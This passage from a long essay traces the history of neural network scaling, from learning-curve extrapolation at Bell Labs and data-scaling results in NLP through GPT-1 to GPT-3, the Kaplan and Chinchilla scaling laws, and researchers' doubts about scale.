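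That luck gave a 40-fold speedup, which is a little over five doublings. This is about 5 years of progress if computers double in speed every year, as Moravec thought they were doing in the late 1990s, or 11 years if they double every two years. The true gain may be smaller, because without video games someone might have trained AlexNet on a large cluster instead.

Software also favored other approaches. The main AI languages until the mid-1990s, LISP and Prolog, suited logical rules, and most people who wanted to build neural networks had to write low-level code. Hooker says better tools arrived in the 2000s. But LeCun's group had its own simulator by the late 1980s, so poor software was probably a bigger obstacle to newcomers than to people already working on neural networks.

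Hooker goes too far in writing that on ordinary processors "it simply wasn't possible to train deep neural networks with multiple layers". LeNet-5 had several layers and was trained on a workstation. Leech and colleagues call the hardware explanation incomplete and credit the many small techniques that made training stable. They cite a calculation that someone who knew the best practice of 2011 would need only 1,032 bits (129 bytes) of further instructions to build an ImageNet model with 95 percent accuracy. This suggests that the field had most of the theory it needed and lacked a few specific techniques, though even short instructions can be very hard to discover.

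*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence the design of hardware, although the word "lottery" suggests they can't. It also recommends writing algorithms for new machines before they are widely available. Influencing hardware design is hard for a small community, since Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Neural network researchers in the 1990s had neither the money nor the customers for such a chip.

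The same thing could happen to today's unpopular ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers, the design behind most large language models, could leave alternatives such as text diffusion without efficient hardware, even if they would be better in the long run.

### How many years are left for neglect to explain

Researchers started running neural networks on graphics chips before the chips were easy to program. Hooker cites one such network from 2004, and by 2006 at least two more groups had published theirs, including one with a convolutional network. They had to express the calculations as drawing operations, which made the programs hard to write and debug, and the speedups were modest. Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006 and released the first version in 2007. It let people program the chips in something close to ordinary code. By 2009, one group's convolutional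 networks ran about a hundred times as fast on graphics chips as on an ordinary processor.

The graphics cards used to train AlexNet went on sale in late 2010, less than two years before the 2012 contest. Training took six days, so a lab willing to wait a month could have used cards a fifth as fast. If speeds doubled every year, such cards were available by about 2008, though with less memory, which might have forced a smaller network. Judging by the hardware available on an ordinary budget, neglect could therefore account for two to four years of the delay in image recognition. Judging by the data, it could account for about three, because ImageNet was released about three years before the contest.

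The view that conventional wisdom was right until AlexNet's components existed is mostly correct about photographs before 2008, but much less convincing as a defence of how few people worked on neural networks. Researchers had to invent some of those components, including good starting weights, rectified units and fast code for graphics chips. A larger community in 1995 would probably have found some of these years earlier. Progress on photographs would still have had to wait for affordable hardware, but Karpathy's results suggest that smaller tasks could have benefited straight away.

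The estimate is larger if neglect includes an unwillingness to spend. According to *AI and compute*, the compute used for well-known results doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and the booms and busts in AI funding hardly affected it. It then began doubling every 3.4 months, and the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold in a period when the old rate would have produced 7-fold growth. Most of that growth came from people paying to use more chips at once. Researchers before 2012 probably could have spent much more too, if anyone had wanted to fund them.

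If Moravec's yearly doubling is extended from 1998, a single researcher's machine reaches a trillion operations a second in 2009. Someone with 100 times the usual budget could have had that speed around 2002, ten years before AlexNet. They would also have needed a way to train one network on hundreds of machines, a way to build ImageNet without an online labelling marketplace, and several techniques nobody had yet found. A funder who somehow knew that it would work could therefore have gained ten years at most. My guess is that a reasonable funder could have gained two to four.

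## Evidence that more data and larger models help, 1993 to 2017

A funder deciding whether to pay for 100 times the usual compute needs to predict what the money will buy. Researchers at Bell Labs had a method for this by 1993. Over the next 24 years, researchers at Microsoft, Google and Baidu measured how much language programs improved with more data. All of this was public before OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018, so other laboratories could have known about it.

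### Predicting a classifier's error from small runs

In 1993, training one network on a full set of 60,000 digits took the Bell Labs group about three weeks. The obvious shortcut was to train every candidate on 10,000 digits and keep the best. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, warned that this could pick the wrong classifier, because the ranking can change as the training set grows. They recommended training on several small sets and fitting a curve to the results:

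error = a + b n^(−c)

Here n is the number of training examples, and a is the floor, the error that remains however much data one adds. The constant b sets how far above the floor the error starts, and c sets how quickly it falls. If a is zero, halving the error takes four times as much data when c is 0.5 and about 1,000 times as much when c is 0.1.

The floor, a, is the hardest of the three to estimate, and the group used the training error to find it. As the training set grows, a classifier's test error falls towards a, while its training error rises towards a because a larger set is harder to fit. If the two errors are always equally far from a, their average is a at every size. For example, if the test error is 25 percent and the training error is 15 percent, the floor is 20 percent, and more data can reduce the test error by at most 5 points.

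For simple classifiers that told the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, fits to runs with up to 2,560 examples correctly predicted the errors at 15,360. The group then tried the method on a version of LeNet with extra feature maps. From three smaller runs, they predicted that the new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one when trained on all 60,000 digits. The result of the full training run agreed well with the prediction.

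Two of the five authors were Jackel and Vapnik, who made their bet about neural networks two years later. So both knew that a network's error could fall predictably with more data, even without a theory of why big networks worked.

One limit of the method is that many later networks fit their training data perfectly, so their training error is zero at every size and can't be used to estimate the floor. The theory of the time also predicted faster learning than usually happens, with c between 0.5 and 1. *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, by Müller, Finke and colleagues, used a supercomputer to confirm a value of 1 for small networks with many examples. Later researchers found much smaller values on real problems.

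### Why long extrapolations are unsafe

Small measurement errors can change the estimated floor a lot. Suppose a classifier has an error of 20 percent with 1,000 training examples, 14 percent with 10,000 and 10 percent with 100,000. The curve through all three points has a floor of 2 percent. The error is 18, 12 and then 8 points above that floor, so every tenfold increase in data cuts the gap by a third.

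With 10,000 test images, the middle measurement has a standard error of 0.35 points. The table shows how the predictions would change if that measurement had been slightly different.

| Middle measurement | Estimated floor | Predicted error, 10 times more data | 1,000 times more | 1 million times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.14% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| 14.00% | 2.0% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 2.7% |
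| 13.80% | 4.0% | 7.7% | 5.4% | 4.3% |

The three curves are almost indistinguishable on the data, and their predictions for the next tenfold increase are nearly the same. But with a million times more data, one predicts more than three times the error of another. The Bell Labs extrapolations covered a factor of six or less, so the floor hardly affected them. A prediction in 2010 of how a language model would perform with 10,000 times more compute would have been much less reliable.

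More runs and less noise help a great deal. OpenAI later used a formula of this kind, with a floor, to predict GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most 10,000 times less compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team made the prediction shortly after the run started, and it was very accurate. But extrapolating from even a precise fit works only if the curve keeps its shape. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, also covers curves that cross and curves where more data doesn't help.

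### A billion words for choosing between "then" and "than"

Banko and Brill (2001), two researchers at Microsoft, wanted a better grammar checker and had to decide whether to work on the algorithm or the data. Their paper, *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, studies the problem of picking the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Nobody has to label the training examples by hand, since any well-edited text already contains the right word.

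They collected a billion words of news, literature, scientific abstracts and government transcripts, about a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. They trained several simple learners on increasingly large portions of it and tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, averaging the results over ten sets of words. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in data, up to the full billion words. One learner's error rate on "then" and "than" fell from 3.8 percent at a million words to 1.2 percent at a billion, and its error rate on "among" and "between" fell from 18 to 10 percent.

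Their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, shows how easily someone could have missed this. When they plotted one learner's accuracy up to a million words, the curve seemed to level off, and anyone who stopped there would have concluded that more data was hardly worth collecting. Steady gains from each tenfold increase in data always look like this on a linear axis, because the last tenfold increase takes up nine tenths of the width.

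The ranking of the learners also changed as the training data grew. One learner, which chose the word that had appeared most often between the same two neighbours, was among the best with a million words of training data and the worst with a billion. But with 10 million words it beat every other learner trained on one million. Banko and Brill concluded that the field should perhaps put much more effort into enlarging its training sets and less into comparing methods on small ones.

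Few people followed this advice, partly because most language problems needed human labels. The two researchers estimated that having people check the part of speech of every word in a billion-word text would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million. When they had the learners label new text instead, accuracy improved a little and then fell. More data also could not fix everything. Of the errors one learner still made after a billion words, 42 percent were in sentences where the features it used, mostly nearby words, were not enough to determine the answer.

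### Two trillion words for translation

Language models predict the next word, so they can be trained on text without labels. Translation programs of the 2000s used them to choose the most natural wording. These were n-gram models, which store how often each short sequence of words occurs in a text. To score "mat" after "the cat sat on the", the program checks how often "mat" followed those words. If it never did, the program drops the earliest word and checks again.

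In a 2005 talk, Franz Och of Google showed a chart of translation quality against the number of training words. Each doubling of the data raised the score by about the same amount, up to well over a trillion words. *First Tragedy, then Parse*, co-written by someone who attended the talk, describes visibly shaken researchers and PhD students wondering what their dissertations were still worth.

Two years later, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described models Google had trained on up to 2 trillion words and word fragments, 2,000 times as much text as Banko and Brill had used. The largest model stored 300 billion sequences. The paper also introduced Stupid Backoff, a way to score sequences missing from the training text with little computation. The standard method, Kneser-Ney smoothing, worked better but needed more computation, and its advantage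 shrank as the data grew.

This was strong evidence for using more data, but much weaker evidence for large neural networks. Banko and Brill's learners did not include a multilayer network, and Google's models were tables of counts, so neither is a case of a neural method eventually overtaking its rivals as data grows, although *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists both as such. A table of counts treats "the cat sat on the mat" and "the kitten sat on the rug" as largely separate facts, so it needs an enormous amount of text to learn what they have in common. Google's models had about as much training text as the neural language models of the early 2020s but nothing like their abilities, so a lot of data was clearly not enough.

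### From the Penn Treebank to the One Billion Word benchmark

Researchers usually tested neural language models on far less text. The Penn Treebank, first released in 1992, has about a million words, mostly from the *Wall Street Journal*, with their grammar marked by hand. It was the standard dataset for parsing, and researchers also used its plain text to compare language models.

A network with 20 million weights has 20 for every word in a dataset of a million words, so it easily overfits. The best way to improve the score was therefore regularisation, meaning anything that makes memorising harder, such as dropout, stopping early or using fewer weights. A larger network often did worse unless its designers also regularised it more. One widely cited model of 2015 was impressive because it matched the best Penn Treebank results with 60 percent fewer weights. With a billion words, the same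 20-million-weight network would have one weight for every 50 words, and would be more likely to have too few weights than too many.

Researchers working on the Penn Treebank thus learned a real skill, but it mattered less with more text. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues at Google, 2016) made the same complaint, saying that overfitting was the main feature of the Penn Treebank task but not the main limit on language modelling, and that many ideas that worked on small datasets failed on larger ones.

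They used a newer benchmark from Google. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) had released almost a billion words of training text, along with baseline results, in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*. The paper reported perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits per word. A model with a perplexity of 30 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between 30 equally likely words. The paper's n-gram baseline had a perplexity of 67.6.

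Neural networks had no clear lead on this benchmark at first. One network scored 68.3 (lower is better), slightly worse than the n-gram baseline. The best single model before 2016 scored 51.3 by combining a network with n-gram features. Jozefowicz and colleagues acknowledged that most recent work at this scale had found that neural networks helped when combined with n-gram models but did worse alone. In 2015, a sceptic of neural networks could fairly have cited these results.

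Jozefowicz and colleagues then got a perplexity of 30.0 with a single network that had a twentieth as many weights, and 23.7 by combining several networks. They used LSTMs, which process a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it as a list of numbers. Increasing the width of one LSTM from 512 to 2,048 units lowered its perplexity from 54.1 to 43.7. Its total number of weights hardly changed, because most of them were in tables for the benchmark's 793,471 different words. Enlarging the part of the network that processes the text therefore helped a lot, which would have been hard to learn from the Penn Treebank.

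The new benchmark was also limited because its sentences were shuffled, so a model could learn nothing from the previous sentence. The benchmark could show that larger networks predicted single sentences better, but not whether they could follow an argument or a story across a page.

### Power laws in four fields

The broadest study came from Baidu's research laboratory in December 2017. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested leading neural networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided each dataset into portions, each roughly twice the size of the last, and searched at each size for the network that did best on held-out data. The work used about 50 years of graphics chip time, spread over many chips.

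In every field, once the training set was large enough for a network to do better than guessing, the error fell as a power law in the size of the training set. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents of these power laws, assuming that the error would approach zero as the training set grew.

| Task | Range of training data | Measure | c | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
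| Translation | up to 130 million word pieces | wrong word pieces | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Language model, words | 0.1 to 40% of One Billion Word | loss | 0.066 | 36,000 times |
| Language model, characters | 0.01 to 4% of One Billion Word | loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Images | 1 to 800 per category | wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech | up to 11,940 hours | wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |

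The rows use different measures, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, language models improved reliably but very slowly, so Hestness and colleagues concluded that the models would need far more data for a significant gain. If the trend continued, going from a billion words to the 500 billion that Banko and Brill thought were on the web in 2001 would lower the loss by about a third. Whether that was worth paying for depended on what a model with a third less loss could do, which nobody had measured.

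They also found that a better design lowered the whole curve but left the exponent c about the same. For example, LSTMs and a quite different kind of recurrent network had nearly identical exponents. This supported scaling because it suggested that the gains from data didn't depend on finding the right design first. They suggested testing new designs on small datasets and then scaling up the best, which works only if the curves don't cross.

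But a low exponent also makes new ideas more valuable compared with data. Changing the training algorithm of the character models lowered their loss by about 5 percent. At their exponent of 0.094, getting the same gain from data takes 1.7 times as much text, while in speech, where the exponent is higher, it takes only 1.2 times as much data. So a language researcher with a fixed budget could accept every result in the paper and still have some reason to prefer ideas to scale.

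None of the networks had reached the point where error stops falling, but the largest training runs had already used up the chips' memory, and some took six weeks.

### Why these results did not redirect the field

The studies measured a model's loss or its score on one task. By 2017 a careful reader could be fairly confident that a larger language model trained on more text would predict text better. The curves did not indicate that such a model would also translate, answer questions or pick up a new task from a few examples. Researchers mostly treated language models as parts of translation and speech programs, so they valued a lower loss for how much it improved those programs. There were a few hints of broader ability. For example, Jozefowicz and colleagues mentioned models trained on film subtitles that could answer simple questions about object colours and facts about people. They took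 this as evidence that language models absorb knowledge, but answering such questions was far from a test of general ability.

Cost explains why universities didn't follow up, since Och's system used over a thousand processor cores. It explains less about the companies, which ran most of these studies. The cost barrier also didn't last. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse*, commercial systems led in translation into English for years, but in 2013 an academic group won convincingly with modest hardware and a more efficient program for training n-gram models. By then, the well-funded groups had begun looking elsewhere for quicker gains, because each improvement required twice as much data and computing.

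The history of translation could also reasonably support the opposite lesson, that a new method is worth more than scaling up an old one further. Google's system stayed a scaled-up table of phrases to the end, and years of work on adding grammar and meaning produced no lasting inventions, which favors scale. But neural networks then abruptly replaced such systems.

Until 2017 there was also a technical obstacle, because an LSTM has to process words one at a time. Its summary at each word depends on its summary at the word before, so a passage of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in a row, however many processors are available. Programmers could keep a graphics chip busy by training on many passages at once, but that uses a lot of memory and becomes less effective as the number of passages grows.

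In June 2017 a team mostly at Google introduced the transformer, which removed this restriction. One of its inventors was Noam Shazeer, who had worked on the 2016 language models. A transformer language model compares each word's representation with those of the words before it, uses the comparisons to give each earlier word a weight, and adds the weighted information to the current word's representation. During training all the words are already known, so the program can do this for every position at once. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length, but they are large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do well.

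If the transformer was the last thing GPT-3 needed, neglect delayed GPT-3 by at most three years, from June 2017 to May 2020. The delay could have been longer if large LSTMs could have done much the same at a price somebody would have paid. The Baidu curves, which came from designs older than the transformer, suggest that large LSTMs would at least have kept improving.

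## The bet on larger language models, from GPT-1 to GPT-3

Between June 2018 and May 2020, OpenAI trained three transformer language models, each more than ten times the size of the one before. The first was fairly small and meant to work around a shortage of labelled examples, and OpenAI only began betting on size later.

### GPT-1 and GPT-2

In June 2018, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, described the model now called GPT-1, a transformer with 12 layers and about 100 million weights. They first pretrained it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), making 100 passes over more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it by adding an output layer and briefly training the whole network on labelled examples of one task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They chose the books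 over the One Billion Word benchmark, which was about the same size, because the benchmark's sentences were shuffled.

The OpenAI researchers who built GPT-1 expected that a model which had learned to predict text would need little redesign for each new task. GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks, often outperforming systems built for a single task. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.6 percent for the previous best system. On one task with only 2,490 labelled examples, it scored almost 6 points below the best earlier result.

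GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with 1.5 billion weights. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained it only to predict the next word in 40 GB of web text. This time the researchers did not fine-tune the model. Web pages already contain examples of many tasks, such as a French sentence followed by its English translation, so a model might learn those tasks by getting good enough at prediction. The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, calls this "a promising path".

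GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs, but OpenAI described its reading comprehension and translation as rudimentary. It answered only 4 percent of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a benchmark of general knowledge. On another question-answering test it scored 55, more than 35 points below the best systems of 2020. The trend across the several sizes OpenAI had trained was more encouraging, because performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights.

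### Why OpenAI's staff believed in scale

Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic, recalls on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He dates the hypothesis to 2017, but also says GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, which would make it mid-2018. Either way, he believed in scale before GPT-2 existed. The document wasn't about language models in particular. Language was one of several bets at OpenAI, which was also putting a lot of compute into networks that played the video game Dota 2.

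OpenAI had published part of the argument in 2018 in *AI and compute*, which said that within many current domains more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". It also estimated that the largest training runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. A company that believed the first claim could therefore expect to improve its models much further by spending more.

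The belief came from experience rather than theory. Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu, whose laboratory later measured power laws in four fields. In 2023, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people still didn't know why scaling works.

### The scaling laws of January 2020

OpenAI then measured the trend for transformers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, leaving out the tables that represent the vocabulary. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted three formulas, each for the case where only one resource is scarce:

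L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, spent in the best way. The loss L is in nats per token, which use the natural logarithm, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, a cut of about 5 percent.

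The shape of the network hardly affected its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of weights. Baidu had earlier found similar exponents for different designs, and both results strengthened the case for scale.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. For ten times more compute, they recommended making the model about five times larger and using only about twice as much data, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict the exponents, since the loss falls faster with data than with weights. Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models because, in their runs, these learned more from each token. It therefore seemed best to spend a fixed budget on training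 a very large model and to stop long before its loss levelled off.

Unlike the Bell Labs learning curve, the formulas include no minimum loss, so they can't hold forever. Kaplan and colleagues also found that they contradict each other. If the amount of data grows as slowly as the paper recommended, loss can fall only as C^(−0.03) under the data formula, but it falls as C^(−0.05) under the compute formula. Beyond about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, the compute formula therefore predicts a lower loss than the data formula permits. Kaplan and colleagues expected the formulas to fail at or before that point, though their estimate of it was uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. A cautious reader in early 2020 could have worried that the gains would end at about three times the compute GPT-3 went on to use, or earlier.

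### GPT-3 and few-shot learning

Despite that warning, OpenAI went ahead. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion weights, the largest of which is GPT-3. Each trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, on a cluster that Microsoft provided. Training a transformer takes about six operations per weight for every token, so the compute was

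6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

This is close to the published figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days. By the same rule, GPT-1 took less than one.

The main experiment tested few-shot learning. A user writes several solved examples of a task, then an unsolved one, and the model continues the text without any change to its weights. For translation, the examples might be English sentences, each followed by its French version. Between 10 and 100 examples usually fit in the input. In the zero-shot version, the input has only an instruction.

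Brown and colleagues thought it "plausible" that few-shot learning would improve strongly with model size, because it depends on skills stored in the weights and loss had fallen smoothly as models grew. They didn't say how much improvement they expected. The table gives some of the results.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
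| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| StoryCloze (ending of a story) | 83.2% | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| HellaSwag (ending of a description) | 78.9% | 79.3% | 85.6% |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 14.6% | 29.9% | 44.5% |

GPT-3 came close to the rival systems, which was a good result because most of them had trained on labelled examples of the task. It still did badly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. A programming error also left some benchmark questions in the training data, including a significant minority of LAMBADA, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues found that the overlap had little effect on the LAMBADA score.

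Few-shot accuracy, averaged over 42 benchmarks, rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) says that GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to do new tasks from few or no examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more weights and data.

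### Why the loss did not predict the abilities

GPT-3's loss was much less surprising than its abilities. Brown and colleagues' models fit a slightly different compute law, which *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses to estimate the loss:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

For C = 3,640, C^(−0.048) is 0.675, and the loss is about 1.73 nats per token. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or 0.895, so it falls by about 10 percent, to 1.55. Halving the loss would take almost 2 million times as much compute. The trend that Kaplan and colleagues had found continued as compute grew by another factor of 100, with only a slight deviation.

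GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, at 1.73 nats compared with about 2.3. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says the loss halved, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the zero-shot score on Natural Questions rose from 4 to 14.6 percent, though no formula connected this rise to the drop in loss. Adding examples to the input doubled GPT-3's score.

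Part of the reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, and any particular ability is irrelevant to most of them. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that learning arithmetic cuts the loss on those tokens by 3 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.00003 nats, too little to notice on a graph where GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 by more than 0.5 nats. Kaplan and colleagues had warned in January 2020 that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

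Tests on small models could also mislead researchers about a method. On LAMBADA, Brown and colleagues presented each passage as a fill-in-the-blank question after several solved examples. This format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 percent but raised GPT-3's by 10 percent. A researcher who had tried it only on a small model would have had good reason to drop it.

Other abilities were easier to extrapolate. Scores on TriviaQA rose smoothly across all eight model sizes, so someone who thought it worth testing the smaller models could have made a fair guess at GPT-3's score.

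### How neglected scaling was

Other laboratories were also training larger models. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes a "gold rush" of ever larger language models after the 2018 success of BERT, a Google model that learned to fill in missing words.

| Model | Announced | Organisation | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | OpenAI | 0.1 billion |
| BERT | October 2018 | Google | 0.3 billion |
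| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | Nvidia | 8 billion |
| T5 | October 2019 | Google | 11 billion |
| Meena | January 2020 | Google | 2.6 billion |
| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

The largest language models grew about 11-fold in the year before February 2020. OpenAI trained none of the three models that held the size record after GPT-2, so it is hard to say that other laboratories neglected scaling. But they had narrower aims. Nvidia wanted to show how to split a model across many chips, Microsoft was demonstrating its training software, and Google built Meena as a chatbot. With T5, Google compared ways of pretraining and then fine-tuned the model for each task.

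These models' results also gave some reason to stop scaling. Turing-NLG was twice the size of Megatron-LM but only 1.5 points more accurate on LAMBADA, and some researchers took this as a sign that further scaling was the wrong path. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which was sympathetic to scaling, also raised the possibility that the curves had started to bend.

The other laboratories missed mainly the few-shot test. Given examples in its input, OpenAI's model with 2.7 billion weights did better on LAMBADA than Turing-NLG, which was six times its size. Nvidia or Microsoft could therefore probably have discovered strong few-shot performance on some tasks with models they already had, at almost no extra cost.

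If the 11-fold yearly growth had continued without OpenAI, somebody would have trained a model as large as GPT-3 by about early 2021, roughly nine months later than OpenAI did. That estimate may be too optimistic, because each tenfold step costs much more than the last. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, nobody had announced an ordinary model even as large as Turing-NLG three months after GPT-3. AI21 Labs and DeepMind followed with models comparable to GPT-3 in 2021. Rivals took that long even after OpenAI had shown what such a model could do, so a delay of one to three years without OpenAI seems more likely.

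### The compute that went to Go

A shortage of compute can't explain why Google didn't train something like GPT-3 first. In 2017 its subsidiary DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI estimates that the project used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute, about half of what GPT-3 used. These estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or three, and by another estimate GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

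Under GPT-3's compute law, a language model trained with the 1,860 petaflop/s-days used for AlphaGo Zero would have a loss of 1.79, only about 3 percent higher than GPT-3's. The transformer was four months old when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, so in principle Google could have trained a language model nearly as good as GPT-3 at about that time.

In practice it would have been harder than this suggests. Many chips can run separate games of Go while exchanging relatively little information, but a language model too large for one chip has to be split across many, which must communicate at every step. Software for doing this well was still being developed when Nvidia built Megatron-LM. DeepMind also had better evidence for its choice, because an earlier version of AlphaGo had already beaten one of the world's best players. In 2017 nobody had shown that a large transformer language model could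 do anything except predict text.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* argues, from an outsider's view, that Google Brain preferred projects with a practical use, and that Google's other laboratory, DeepMind, expected to build general intelligence from separately invented parts, scaling up each one once it worked. On that view, DeepMind was willing to spend heavily on a method only after it had worked on a hard problem. GPT-2's scores in 2019 would hardly have met that standard.

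### What the believers missed

OpenAI was right that scale would help but wrong about how to divide compute between model size and data. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per weight. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that about twenty would have been better. They trained more than 400 models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. In one experiment, they fixed the compute and varied the model's size. Each compute budget had a best size. Larger models were trained on too little data, and smaller ones had too few weights. As the budget grew, the best size and the best amount of data grew at about the same rate.

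DeepMind tested the finding on a large model, Chinchilla, which was trained with the same compute as the company's earlier model Gopher but was a quarter of the size.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Kaplan and colleagues had a formula for the combined effect of size and data:

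L = [(8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.8 + 5.4 × 10¹³ / D]^0.095

The formula gives a loss of 1.71 for Gopher and 1.74 for Chinchilla. The models were trained on different text, so only the order of the losses means much, and the formula wrongly ranks Gopher ahead. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks, including the exam-style benchmark MMLU, where it scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

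Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the mistake to the step size in gradient descent. Researchers usually shrink it over the course of training, and the loss drops as the steps get smaller. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for about 130 billion tokens and treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. At those points the steps were still large, so the losses were higher than in a run planned to end there, which distorted the comparison between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had checked whether the schedule mattered, but only for fully trained models, and they advised stopping well before that point. Most of their models were also small, many with fewer than 100 million weights.

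With the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI could have followed the twenty-tokens-per-weight ratio by training a model with about 51 billion weights on about a trillion tokens. It had collected only about 500 billion tokens, so it would have needed to gather more text or repeat some of it. The smaller model would also have been cheaper to run, which is why many developers now train small models on far more than twenty tokens per weight.

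Finding this mistake would have taken little compute. The largest runs in the fixed-compute experiment took about 35 petaflop/s-days each, 1 percent of GPT-3's total. The contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had noticed was also a clue, because it arose from how slowly their recommended amount of data grew. If data grows as the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, then under the data formula the loss can fall as C^(−0.048), and the contradiction almost disappears. But for two years most developers of the largest models, including DeepMind with Gopher, kept to about 300 billion training tokens and added weights instead.

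## Why most researchers doubted language-model scaling

Two years after GPT-3, most researchers in natural language processing (NLP) still doubted that scale would be enough. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in the field in May and June 2022. Only 17 percent agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the computers and data that could become available this century, would practically solve any important problem in NLP. On average, respondents guessed that 47 percent of their colleagues would agree, the largest error in the survey.

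Seventy-two percent also said the field focused too much on scale, and half thought some important problems would require representations of language grounded in linguistic theory. But 57 percent saw recent large models as significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The statement about solving any important problem is so broad that someone could reject it and still think scaling worth funding.

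The results come from 327 people, about 5 percent of those who had published enough to qualify. Nearly three quarters worked at universities, and many had found the survey through Twitter. This sample could have skewed the results, but only an enormous bias would have turned a majority in favor of scaling into 17 percent.

Conformity is also a poor explanation for the doubt. A typical doubter wrongly thought that about half the field disagreed with them, so they probably had reasons of their own.

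### Meaning and form

The most fundamental objection was that a program can't learn what text means by predicting it. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and what the speaker intends to communicate, which concerns something outside language. By these definitions, a model trained only on form has no access to what speakers intend, and training it on more text only adds more form.

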